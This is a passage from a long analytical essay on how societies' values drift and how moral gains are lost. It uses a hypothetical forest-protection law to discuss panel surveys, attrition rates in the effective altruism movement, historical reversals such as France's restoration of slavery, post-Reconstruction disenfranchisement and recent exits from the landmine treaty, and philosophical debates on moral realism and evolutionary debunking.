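Many of the questions in these surveys are about policies or institutions, and people can change their answers without changing their values. If the pollsters had asked whether the logging ban should stay, the townspeople would have changed their answer once the new dam supplied their water. It helps to ask about the value and the policy separately. Vishwanath (2025) did this in *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances*, using six American panels from between 1992 and 2020, and found that egalitarian and traditionalist values drove changes in voters' views on policy.

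A steady answer can mislead as well, because it doesn't necessarily express a deep value. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, studied two panels with more than 22,000 people and found no convincing evidence that steady opinions reflect deep values. Someone who has supported the forest law for thirty years may love the forest, or may belong to a party that has always backed the law.

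### Values that outlast their causes

Surveys cover only a few decades, but the founders want the forest to stand for centuries. To look further back, economists compare people whose ancestors lived in different conditions. Nunn (2022) reviews this work in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* and uses a simple model to explain why customs outlast the conditions that produced them.

In the model, each person chooses between two actions, and only one of them suits the current environment. The right action brings a benefit of β and the wrong one a loss of β. Some people pay a cost κ to find out which is right. The others, whom Nunn calls traditionalists, copy a random member of the previous generation. Copying costs nothing, but it may go wrong if the environment has changed. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one.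 Tradition survives if κ/β is greater than Δ, and the share of traditionalists settles at

*x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

If β is 1, κ is 0.5 and Δ, which measures how often the world changes, is 0.1, about 89% of people are traditionalists, who rely on their elders. If Δ rises to 0.4, only a third are. An estimate of how fast values change that is based on a quiet century may therefore be too low for a turbulent one.

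When the environment does change, the non-traditionalists switch at once and the others follow gradually. After *n* generations, the share still following the old custom is *x*ⁿ. With *x* at 0.8, that is about half the population after three generations and a quarter after six. Support for an old forest could therefore last long after the original reasons for it had gone. Nunn's model can explain why values change slowly, but people in it abandon a custom only because circumstances have changed, so it doesn't cover a society that stops caring about forests for no practical reason.

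There is good evidence that some traits persist. Nunn cites studies in which the descendants of immigrants still resemble people in their ancestors' countries in fertility, trust and women's employment. Habits can persist even when they leave people worse off. The economist David Atkin studied Indians who moved to another state and kept eating the foods of their old one, though these often cost more in the new state. The worst affected consumed 7% fewer calories than they would have if they had adopted local tastes.

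The effects of the distant past tend to be small, however. Across seven studies, on subjects ranging from ancestors' farming tools to the independence of medieval Italian cities, the more credible estimates are that a one standard deviation change in the historical cause shifts the modern trait by about 0.1 standard deviations. Some of the effects are also disputed. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found lower trust among Africans whose ancestors lived where slave raiding was heaviest. Morgan Kelly showed that this result is no longer statistically significant without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. But those respondents are about a quarter of the sample, so it is hard to justify leaving them out.

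The figure of 0.1 relates one thing, such as slave raiding, to a different thing, such as trust. It isn't the share of an earlier value that has lasted, so it doesn't imply that at most a tenth of any change the founders made to their culture would survive. The studies also compare groups with each other, so they can't detect an inheritance that all the groups share. If Christianity had shaped Spain and Sweden equally, a comparison of the two would find no effect. And because the seven studies mostly concern the side effects of wars, trade and farming, they give little idea of how well people do when they set out to pass on a value.

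### People who leave a cause

The founders might also want to know how long committed people stay committed. Some of the few figures available come from the effective altruism movement. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) listed 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement and kept in touch with. Sixteen had been giving about half of their income or making a comparable effort, and nine of them still were five years later. The other 22 had been giving about a tenth or its equivalent, and eight still were.

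This was an informal count of one person's contacts, and it mixed large changes with smaller ones. Most of the seven who left the first group seem to have cut back to about a tenth rather than given up.

Leaving a community is a poor measure of changed values. People may leave because they move to a city where they know nobody in the movement, or take a job that leaves them no time. One commenter on Savoie's post, who had recently had a baby, was insulted that other members kept assuming they no longer cared about having a high impact. The commenter suspected that they had missed opportunities to contribute as a result. Other people may stay for the friendships after losing interest in the cause, and a count of departures will leave them out.

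### From a share to a yearly rate

To compare groups that people followed for different lengths of time, it helps to convert each result to a yearly rate. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that someone who is still involved will leave in the next year. If it is constant, a share (1 − *h*)ⁿ remains after *n* years. If a share *D* has left by then,

*h* = 1 − (1 − *D*)^(1/*n*)

Another commenter on Savoie's post looked up the 17 people on the 2011 team of an effective altruist organisation and judged that about 25% were no longer highly dedicated after 6.5 years. The yearly rate is 1 − 0.75^(1/6.5), or 4.3%. Dividing 25% by 6.5 gives 3.8%, which is too low because the number of people who are still highly dedicated shrinks each year.

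The table applies the formula to other groups in the movement. The first two rows are Savoie's.

| Group | People | Years | Share who left or cut back | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts giving about half | 16 | 5 | 44% | 10.9% |
| Contacts giving about a tenth | 22 | 5 | 64% | 18.3% |
| Everyone at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Speakers at the same retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% | 0.7% |
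| Respondents to a 2014 survey | about 1,500 | 4 | 40% | 12.0% |

The rates vary widely, partly because the speakers were deeply involved and many of the survey's respondents were not. Some respondents may also have skipped the later questionnaire without having left. One attempt to pool several such samples found that an average of about 23% left over five years, with a 90% interval of roughly 5% to 41%.

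Projecting any of these rates forward is risky. Two years after the count of the 2011 team, a commenter estimated that a rate of about 5% should have produced 1.4 more departures, but could find none. A second commenter then pointed to one person who had left, and a third to one who had come back. With so few people, this proves very little. Even if the true rate were still 4.3%, the chance that all 13 remaining members would stay for two more years is almost one in three.

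A better reason to expect the rate to fall is that the people most likely to leave tend to go first. Suppose 100 people join a cause. Half are firmly attached and have a 1% chance of leaving each year, and the other half have a 20% chance. After five years about 64 remain, an average loss of 8.6% a year. If that rate continued, only 7 would remain after thirty years. With these two groups, 37 would remain, almost all from the firmly attached half, even though nobody had become more committed.

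For the forest law, the estimate could instead be too low. If every naturalist kept the same values for life, their yearly rate of value change would be zero, but they would all eventually die, and their children might not care about the forest.

### Recognising errors in the data

Several common errors leave signs that the founders could look for:

- If people are answering at random, those who change their answer at the second interview are about as likely as not to change back at the third.
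- If the question now refers to something different, answers shift around a particular date. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, confidence in the executive branch showed clear lasting change only in the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews.
- If the sample has changed, the trend weakens when researchers keep only those who took part throughout. Jackson and Medvedev ran this check on 33 countries with data from three decades, and the divergence remained.
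- If the less committed have stopped replying, their earlier answers will differ from those of the people who still reply, and the group will look steadier than it is.
- If the choice of answers is too coarse, views can move for years without changing a "yes" to a "no", and then many people may switch at about the same time.

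## When moral gains have been undone

The founders can learn from a survey that support for the forest is falling, but not whether a later majority would undo something an earlier majority had won. To help judge that, they can look at past cases of moral regression, which is the loss of an earlier moral gain in belief, law or practice. Calling any change a gain assumes a standard that others may dispute, but few people today would deny that the end of slavery was one.

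It is harder to say why people undid the gains in the table below, or tried to. As with the forest law, their values may have changed, or the only change may have been in their circumstances or in who held power.

| Gain | Won | Lost | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of slavery in French colonies | 1794 | 1802 | 1848 |
| Black Americans' civil and voting rights in the South | 1866–1870 | 1877–1908 | 1964–1965 |
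| Legal sex between men in Soviet Russia | 1922 | 1934 | 1993 |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines in five European states | 2003–2012 | 2025–2026 | Not yet |
| Ban on female genital cutting in the Gambia | 2015 | Repeal failed in 2024 | |

### Slavery in the French colonies

In August 1791 enslaved people rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, the colony that is now Haiti. Two years later, French officials there, who needed their help against Spain and Britain, declared them free. The National Convention in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies on 4 February 1794. Deputies appealed to the rights of man, but some also hoped that emancipation would spread to British colonies and ruin an enemy.

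The decree never took effect in Martinique, which British troops occupied, or on France's Indian Ocean islands, where settlers sent the government's agents away. When Britain made peace in 1802 and agreed to return Martinique, Napoleon Bonaparte's government passed a law that kept slavery there. It also sent troops to Guadeloupe and restored slavery on the island, where people had been free for eight years. Another French army failed to subdue Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. Slavery lasted until 1848 in the remaining colonies.

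France's restoration of slavery in 1802 seems to have resulted mostly from a change in power and circumstances. The Senate, not voters, had chosen the legislators, and Bonaparte had recently removed several critics. Planters and merchants who had always wanted slavery had regained their influence, and the government needed Black soldiers less in peacetime. In Haiti, abolition survived because the freed people had an army. French public opinion may also have shifted, but nobody measured it.

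### Black Americans' rights after Reconstruction

After the American Civil War, Congress ended slavery, made Black Americans citizens and, in the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. During this period, known as Reconstruction, Black men in the South voted in large numbers and perhaps 2,000 held public office.

White Southerners attacked these gains, first with violence and later through law. Armed groups murdered Black voters and officials. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Reconstruction governments. From 1890, Southern states adopted new constitutions with poll taxes and literacy tests that officials could apply as they pleased. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Most Black Southerners could not vote freely until after the Voting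 Rights Act of 1965.

For some seventy years, the Fifteenth Amendment did very little for the people it was meant to protect, even though nobody repealed it and it is about as hard to change as any American law. The founders should bear this in mind if they are thinking of putting protection for the forest in a constitution.

The white Southerners who led the reversal had mostly opposed equal rights from the start, so their values had not drifted. Northern politicians lost interest in enforcing these rights, especially after the financial crash of 1873, which may reflect a real change in their values. But Northern support for those rights was probably weak to begin with. In 1865, voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota refused to let Black men vote in their own states.

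The loss of power may also have later changed people's values. White children born in the South after 1890 grew up with segregation as the norm, and many were taught at school that Reconstruction had been a mistake.

### Homosexuality in Soviet law

The Bolsheviks scrapped the tsarist criminal code after the revolution of 1917, and Soviet Russia's first code, in 1922, contained no ban on sex between men. In September 1933 Genrikh Yagoda, a chief of the secret police, reported to Stalin that his officers had arrested about 130 men in Moscow and Leningrad, and accused the men of building spy networks. Within months the government made sex between men a crime again, punishable by up to five years in prison, and Russia kept the ban until 1993.

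Historians disagree about whether anyone intended the first change as a moral gain. Some see it as a side effect of throwing out the old code. Dan Healey, in *Homosexual Desire in Revolutionary Russia* (2001), argues that the jurists left the ban out deliberately. Either way, a small group made both decisions without consulting the public, so the changes in the law are weak evidence of what most Soviet citizens valued. The leaders' own values may have changed, since they also made divorce harder in 1936, but they had practical reasons too, including wanting more births.

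### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Russia, China and the United States never joined, but for years the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided using the mines.

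A member of the Mine Ban Treaty can leave by giving notice and explaining why. The exit takes effect six months later, or when the war ends if the country is fighting one at that point. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). All five have now left, with Poland's exit taking effect on 20 February 2026. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. New members have also joined, and Global Rift put total membership at 162 in December 2026.

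Ukraine's case shows why the five governments did not wait until they were at war to leave. Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005 and cannot leave while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine argued that it could not have foreseen its present circumstances, but ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, finds that argument hard to sustain because the treaty is meant to restrain armies in war. The brief concludes that the five governments left while they still lawfully could. The rule against leaving during a war was meant to keep countries in the treaty when they were most tempted to leave, but it also gave countries that feared war a reason to leave early.

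The governments deny that their values have changed. Poland wrote in its notice that it was withdrawing "with deep regret" and added, "Our values remain unchanged" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025).

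Such promises are easy to make. The governments' actions since then give some better evidence, but it is mixed. Estonia's defence minister said in 2025 that the country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines (Euronews, 2025). According to ICDS, the planned Baltic defences along the Russian and Belarusian borders would include mines only once fighting had started. But Abramson notes that Finland, Lithuania and Poland were planning to produce new mines. On the day Poland left the treaty, its deputy defence minister told the Associated Press (2026) that Poland would use them to defend its eastern border.

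Changed circumstances still seem the best explanation. All five governments pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and most had kept the ban for about twenty years before it. The invasion is like the war that raises the price of timber in the forest example. But the treaty was meant to apply in wartime, and a government committed to never using mines would have had no reason to leave when war came near. The five countries probably never valued the ban that highly, and while they felt safe, they hadn't had to choose between it and their defence.

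American policy on landmines has gone back and forth between presidents. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the stricter policy that the Biden administration had adopted in 2022. Russia had already invaded Ukraine when Biden's officials wrote that policy, so a change of government explains this reversal better than a new threat does.

### The Gambia keeps its ban

In 2020, 73% of women in the Gambia had undergone female genital cutting, which opponents call female genital mutilation. President Yahya Jammeh surprised many Gambians by banning it in 2015. According to an analysis reported in *Navigating the politics of backlash* (Somji, 2025), Jammeh, an autocrat whose country depended on foreign aid, did this more to impress foreign governments than out of any commitment to women's rights.

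For almost eight years nobody enforced the law or seriously tried to repeal it. In August 2023, a court convicted a cutter and two mothers over the cutting of eight girls. A prominent imam paid their fines, and the country's Supreme Islamic Council called on the government to reconsider the ban. In March 2024 a member of parliament, Almameh Gibba, introduced a bill to lift it. Only 4 of the 47 members present voted against the bill at its second reading.

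Four months later, parliament rejected the bill by 34 votes to 19. *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban* (Touray, 2026) reports that 42 members had voted to advance it in March, so at least 23 of them did not support it in July. So many people probably did not change their terminal values in four months. Some may have learned more about the harm, because campaigners lobbied them hard and a parliamentary committee spent the time hearing evidence. But Somji describes members who privately opposed cutting and had been afraid to say so. When the committee recommended keeping the ban, they could vote for its report at less political risk. Foreign donors had also threatened to withdraw funding.

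Public opinion, at least among women, had been moving towards the ban's aim for years before the attempt at repeal. In 2013, 65% of Gambian women thought the practice should continue, but by 2020 only 46% did. The first real use of the law set off the attempt to repeal it. The founders' forest might be in a similar position if loggers ignored its protection for years, since nobody would bother to repeal the law until someone went to prison under it.

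The ban is still at risk because Gibba and others have asked the Supreme Court to strike it down as a violation of cultural and religious freedom. The state began its defence in July 2026, as The Point's *Supreme Court rejects plaintiffs' bid to expunge National Assembly records* (2026) reports, and the case was still going on in September, according to The Point's *Editors urged to uphold accuracy in reporting FGM case*. Somji expected the court to uphold the law but thought prosecutions would remain rare. Over half of Gambian girls aged five to nine have been cut, so parliament's 2024 decision mainly preserved a legal gain that most families had yet to put into practice.

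### Gains that have held

Many gains have lasted much better. In 1981, Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery, and no recognised state has since restored a legal right to own people. Ending slavery in practice has been harder than abolishing it in law. Islamic State fighters enslaved thousands of Yazidis in 2014, and the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

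Women's right to vote has also been very stable. Since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, hardly any national government has taken it away from women while letting men keep it, though dictators have usually made voting meaningless for everyone. An earlier reversal happened in New Jersey, where women who owned enough property could vote until 1807, when the legislature restricted voting to white men.

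Some countries have restored the death penalty after abolishing it, but not always for long. The Philippines abolished it in 1987, restored it in 1993 and abolished it again in 2006.

Some gains may last partly because they give their beneficiaries the means to defend them. A party that wanted to stop women voting would first have to win an election in which women vote. Freed people in Haiti could fight to defend their freedom, but Black Southerners lost their protection once white Southerners had driven them from the polls. The civilians whom a landmine ban protects may live in another country or be born after the war, so they may be unable to defend the ban. An old forest cannot vote or fight, so it will always depend on people who care about it or profit from it.

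### Whether abolition was bound to happen

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. He draws on *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's study of why a campaign against the slave trade arose in Britain in the 1780s. If people had always been going to abolish slavery once they became richer and freer, the founders could hope that similar forces would keep other gains in place.

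Brown points out that many Britons had disliked slavery long before then and done nothing about it. He gives the American Revolution a large role in turning that dislike into a campaign. British politicians and American rebels had accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the country still deserved moral respect. Without the war, the planters of Virginia and Jamaica might have stayed in one empire and lobbied together against abolition.

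Eric Williams gave the older economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined and industrialists lost interest in protecting them. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still valuable when Britain banned the trade in 1807. After 1833, Britain paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending. MacAskill also points to the Netherlands, which was rich and commercial but never had much of an abolitionist movement, and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

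These facts are strong evidence against the idea that Britain simply stopped profiting from slavery. They are weaker evidence against the view that economic and political change made abolition likely by other routes. Larger towns, cheaper print and wider literacy helped ordinary people to organise, and in 1792 about 390,000 of them signed petitions against the slave trade. Enslaved people also made slavery more dangerous and expensive by rebelling, as in Saint-Domingue in 1791 and Jamaica in 1831. Vermont and Pennsylvania had acted against slavery before the British campaign began. Quakers and other activists wrote to each other across the Atlantic, so the American and British efforts were not independent, but they suggest that abolition had more than one possible starting point.

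Much of the dispute depends on how long a delay one considers. Suppose Britain's campaign had never happened, and in each later half-century there was a 20% chance that another would start and succeed. The chance of no success in two hundred years would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the chance in each half-century were 50%, it would be only 6%. Brown's evidence is good reason to think that abolition could have come much later than it did. MacAskill's stronger claim, that slavery could still be widespread and legal today, depends on whether the chance in each half-century was closer to 20% or 50%, and Brown's evidence gives much less guidance on that.

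Even if abolitionists needed a great deal of luck to start a campaign against rich and well-organised slave owners, abolition might be very hard to undo. Anyone who wanted to restore slavery today would have no such group to rely on, and would face billions of people who grew up thinking it monstrous. The founders can therefore learn more from the dispute over contingency about gains that people may never make than about gains they may lose.

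### How common reversals are

The table includes only cases where someone undid a moral gain or tried to, so it cannot show how often people undo moral gains. Five reversals would be far more worrying out of twenty gains than out of two thousand, and there is no agreed list of all the gains. Reversals are also hard to count, since the exits from the landmine treaty could count as one reversal or five.

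People also choose the examples by their present values. All three of the older reversals in the table eventually ended, but that is limited reassurance, because if one had lasted and people had come to approve of it, it probably wouldn't be on the list. Many campaigners for Prohibition in the United States believed that banning alcohol would protect women and children from violence and poverty, and they got the ban into the Constitution in 1919. Americans repealed it in 1933, and few now call the repeal a moral regression, though some of the campaigners surely did.

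The landmine treaty, unusually, has a full list of members, so we can roughly estimate how often countries leave. It has averaged about 150 members over 27 years, or some 4,000 country-years, and five have left. That is about one exit per 800 country-years, or a 0.12% chance of leaving each year. If that rate were the same for every country and constant over time, a member would have about an 89% chance of still belonging after a century.

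But the exits were clustered, with none for over a quarter of a century and then five within two months of each other. At the start of 2025, eight members shared a land border with Russia. Five of them have left and Ukraine has tried to suspend the treaty, which leaves only Norway and Belarus. A low average exit rate was little help in predicting what those eight would do once Russia had invaded one of them. Likewise, the founders would do better to ask what kind of crisis could make people want the timber, and how likely it is, than to rely on how rarely parliaments repeal forest laws.

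The French case shows that a country can restore slavery after abolishing it, and the American case shows that a constitutional guarantee can fail while its text stays in force. None of the five cases clearly shows a public undoing a moral gain because it no longer held the value behind it. That isn't strong evidence that such cases are rare, because good surveys have existed for less than a century and a slow change of values leaves fewer records than a coup or a war.

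### Telling a change of values from a change of power

After a reversal, the founders' allies will want to know which kind it is, because the remedy depends on the kind. They could start with the people who made the decision. If legislators who once supported the law now oppose it, either their reasons or their incentives have changed. If new people have replaced them, the allies should find out what those people believed ten years earlier. Even if the newcomers have not changed their minds, the voters who elected them may have.

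The speed of a reversal is another clue to its cause. Panel surveys suggest that adults rarely make lasting changes to their views over a few years. When a parliament reverses itself in four months, as the Gambia's did, fear, pressure or new information is a much more likely cause than a lasting change in views. A slow reversal is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either changing views or a faction gradually gaining power.

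It also helps to ask people privately what they think, including those the reversal will harm as well as those in charge. If those in power need violence or rigged elections to keep a reversal in place, as white Southerners did, many people probably still hold the old value. A lack of protest is weaker evidence that people have given it up, since they may be too frightened to object.

The allies can also look at related issues. If a country leaves the landmine treaty but keeps paying to clear old minefields and treat the injured, its people probably still care about civilians. If it also cuts that spending and its leaders begin to mock the victims, a change of values becomes more plausible.

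The best but slowest test is whether people want the old rule back once the circumstances that seemed to cause the reversal have passed. If Finland and Poland stayed outside the treaty long after Russia had stopped being a threat, that would be evidence that their values had changed. Even then, the allies would have to allow for habit and for the new mine factories, whose owners and workers would have their own reasons to oppose rejoining.

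## Judging whether a change of values is a loss

A hundred years after the founders pass their forest law, a legislature repeals it because people have stopped caring about old forests for their own sake. This time no change in circumstances, such as a beetle infestation or a war that destroyed houses, explains the vote. The few remaining naturalists call the repeal a moral regression, while their neighbours think the country has outgrown a sentimental attachment to trees.

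Anyone who calls a change of values progress has to answer two questions: what would make a change an improvement, and whether the actual change meets that test. *Vindicating moral progress* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, keeps these questions apart. Anyone who calls a change a loss has to answer the equivalent questions. Describing the change more carefully won't settle whether it is a loss, because people may judge it by different standards: their own present values, what they take to be moral truth, whether the new values help a society survive, or how the change came about.

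### By present values

If a country's founders judge by what they value now, almost any change in values will look like a loss. Suppose they give forests 80% of the weight and housing 20%, while their successors give forests 30% and housing 70%. In the founders' day the country scores 90 out of 100 for its forests and 40 for its housing. A century later it scores 20 for forests and 95 for housing.

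| | By the founders' weights | By the successors' weights |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' country | 80 | 55 |
| The successors' country | 35 | 72.5 |

The founders would say that the country has got much worse, and their successors would say that it has got much better. Each group has correctly assessed the country by its own values. Most pairs of generations would disagree in this way, because each generation tends to build the country it wants.

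Even if values followed a random walk, people looking back would see them moving towards their own views. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about the modern West in their essay for Forethought. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people brought up with those values would presumably see their history as progress too.

We can test a story of progress by picking a fixed standard and looking for losses as well as gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse try this with total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing. By that standard, smaller families may have been an enormous loss. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Governments also imprison far more people than they used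 to, and excessive caution has held back nuclear power and new medicines. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now slaughter some 200 million chickens a day.

A utilitarian could dispute any of these examples, as the essay acknowledges. Factory farming also seems to be a loss in practice more than in values. Few people in 1900 had strong views about the welfare of hens, and farmers moved them indoors because it made eggs and meat cheaper. But the list shows how much a story of steady progress can leave out. People may also be reluctant to mention a moral loss because that can mean defending a view that has become taboo.

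Judging by present values allows a little more change than the table suggests, because people also have views about their own values. Someone may wish they cared more about strangers in distant countries, and would be pleased if their grandchildren did. The founders could likewise list the changes in their own values that they would welcome, but their successors might see no reason to accept the list.

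### By moral truth

If moral realism is correct, either the naturalists or their neighbours may be wrong about what is valuable, and a change of values is a loss if it takes people further from the truth. A realist may also expect such losses to be temporary, much as a geologist expects later geologists to know more about rocks.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that history supports this hope. He thinks liberal values are objectively correct, and defines them as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Torture and colonial rule have lost most of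 their defenders.

These changes fit together, have continued in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but that wouldn't explain why women got the vote or why war lost its glamour. Huemer thinks a separate explanation for each change would require too much coincidence. He prefers the simple explanation that liberalism is correct and people have slowly been finding this out.

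Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery could help to explain its abolition, even though moral facts don't physically cause anything. He thinks people have a very fallible ability to grasp moral truths by reasoning, as they grasp truths of mathematics. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism. Reformers like him tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influential jobs, so they improve their society's moral views a little, and later reformers build on that. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate in this way, and slavery is unjust, then it was predictable that people would eventually condemn and abolish it.

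This view is too favourable to reformers. In the early twentieth century, professors, doctors and writers led the campaign for eugenics, and American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. Huemer could reply that other reformers later discredited eugenics. But the mistake lasted for decades, which would be enough time to cut down the founders' forest.

In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander objects that societies did not reach liberal values independently. Important people wear ties in France, China and Nigeria, but nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct fashion. India has a parliament like Britain's largely because Britain ruled India. The trend also depends on the period examined. From about 1450, Western countries spent centuries acquiring colonies, so an observer in 1750 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that colonialism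 was morally right.

Rising wealth is a rival explanation that also avoids the coincidence. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Robin Hanson notes that one of the two main scales on which nations' values differ is strongly correlated with their wealth. Countries also move along this scale as they grow richer. If wealth makes whole societies more liberal, this single cause could account for many of Huemer's trends without appealing to moral truth.

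Huemer replies that the wealthy aristocrats of the past were not at all liberal and oppressed everybody else. He also doubts that evolution could have prepared people for life in rich societies, since hardly any of their ancestors lived in one. But the correlation is between whole countries, and Hanson says that people with these values are no richer than their compatriots, so rich aristocrats in poor societies are weak evidence against it. We can also see that values and wealth have risen together without knowing how genes and wealth interact.

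Hanson also argues that learning should not produce steady trends. Suppose a careful person thinks it 60% likely that forests matter for their own sake, and expects new evidence to move this to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The average is still 60%. Anyone who could foresee ending up at 90% ought to be at 90% already, so a rational person's beliefs should change unpredictably. That is true of ideal reasoners, but Huemer's account is about biased people who correct their errors in small steps. Such people can learn and still show a steady trend, as geologists did when their estimates of the Earth's age rose from thousands of years to billions over two centuries.

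Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries' values have recently diverged is harder for Huemer to explain. The divergence may be only a pause in a longer convergence, and a realist can accept that societies might take a few centuries to converge, but the forest might not last that long.

Even if moral realism is true, people might not converge on the same values, because they might be unable to discover the truth or might not care enough to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many past gains happened because the people who suffered an injustice protested, argued and went on strike. Chickens and old forests cannot do this, and people who never come into existence cannot object to not being created. A process that has reliably ended injustices to people who could speak up might therefore do nothing for any of them.

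### Evolution and moral belief

A debunking argument is meant to undermine a belief by showing that its cause had nothing to do with whether it was true. If a hypnotist implanted someone's conviction that forests are sacred, the conviction might still be correct, but the person would have no good reason to trust it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street makes a similar argument about moral beliefs in general.

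Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People who felt they ought to care for their children, for instance, left more surviving descendants than those who didn't. Street asks realists how this process was related to moral truth. If the two were unrelated, only an extraordinary coincidence could have brought our values anywhere near the truth. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

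Realists could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Caring for children helps a family line survive whether or not it is objectively good, so biologists can explain the attitude without mentioning moral truth. Anti-realists avoid the problem because they hold that what is valuable depends on what people value, so they don't have to explain a coincidence between our values and an independent moral truth.

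If Street is right, a realist should be much less confident that values will improve over time. People could still come to agree, because they belong to the same species and start from similar feelings. But they might agree on an error, and reflection might not reveal it, because they would be judging some of their evolved values by others.

Huemer tries to use the argument to support his own view. He says it should mostly discredit illiberal beliefs, because evolution and culture can easily explain why people favour their own group and admire conquerors, and liberal values oppose those tendencies. This helps his case a little, but sympathy and fairness probably have evolutionary origins too. Alexander suggests that compassion and hostility to strangers are both natural drives, and that societies cultivate whichever suits their situation. In the American South, where there was cotton to grow,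 people found reasons to think slavery acceptable. On this view, liberals still rely on evolved feelings, but have extended some of them at the expense of others.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell develop a more detailed account of this kind in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people have evolved to respond to signs of danger from outsiders. Where strangers tend to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce food, people develop moralities that reserve most of their concern for their own group. Where life is safe and prosperous, they can extend their concern to foreigners and even to other species. Certain water fleas are similarly flexible, growing a protective helmet only when they detect predators.

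Buchanan and Powell count the growth of inclusive morality as progress, but their account gives no reason to think it will last. A war, an epidemic, or a politician who persuades people that they are in danger when they are not could reverse it. Realists and anti-realists can both accept this, with realists saying that safety lets people see moral truths that fear had hidden and anti-realists saying that it simply changes what people care about. For the founders, it matters whether people lost interest in the forest while frightened or poor, because interest lost that way may return when conditions improve.

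### Criticising successors without moral truth

Anti-realists don't have to approve of whatever later generations choose. The naturalists can sincerely say that it was wrong to fell the forest while believing that this judgement expresses their own values and not an independent fact. They can add that it would have been wrong even if everybody had been in favour, because that is also a moral judgement.

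They may also be able to show that the successors are mistaken by their own standards. Perhaps the successors protect old cathedrals because cathedrals cannot be replaced, and have never considered that the forest can't be either. Perhaps they would be ashamed if they saw the stumps. Such criticism can change minds, but it depends on what the successors already care about. On Street's view, someone whose cruel values were perfectly consistent and well informed would be making no mistake, though other people could still have every reason to stop them.

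An anti-realist has a harder time admitting that their own deepest values may be mistaken, because if no independent moral truth exists, it isn't obvious what they would be mistaken about. The philosopher Simon Blackburn proposes that when people wonder whether they are wrong, they are wondering whether an improved version of themselves, who might know more, have a better imagination or be less selfish, would disagree. This explains most doubts well. For example, a founder who suspects she is being unfair to the people who once lived in the forest can suppose she would think differently if she had met them.

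Andy Egan objected in 2007 that Blackburn's proposal leaves out one kind of error. Suppose the founder has a conviction so deep that no change she would regard as an improvement could dislodge it. On the proposal, she then seems unable to be wrong about it. Yet if her successors held the opposite conviction just as deeply, she could still say that they were wrong. It is implausible that she would be immune to an error that everyone else could make.

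In practice, she can't tell which of her convictions are that deep, because she can't try out every possible improvement. She therefore has reason to doubt each of them. But she can't easily doubt all her deepest values and her idea of improvement at the same time, because she would have nothing left to judge them by. A realist can make sense of the idea that they are all wrong, but has no better way of checking whether they are.

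### By what helps a culture survive

Hanson avoids asking which values are true and asks whether a society with those values can last. He thinks modern societies have lost the process that used to keep their values useful, and in *Our Big Oops* he argues as follows:

1. Humans owe their success to copying one another. Over time, groups with helpful customs grew, and groups with harmful ones shrank or disappeared.
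2. This only works if there are many different cultures and the failing ones are replaced quickly enough to keep up with new circumstances and with accidental changes in custom.
3. Three centuries ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed reluctantly, and war, famine and disease destroyed many of those that went astray.
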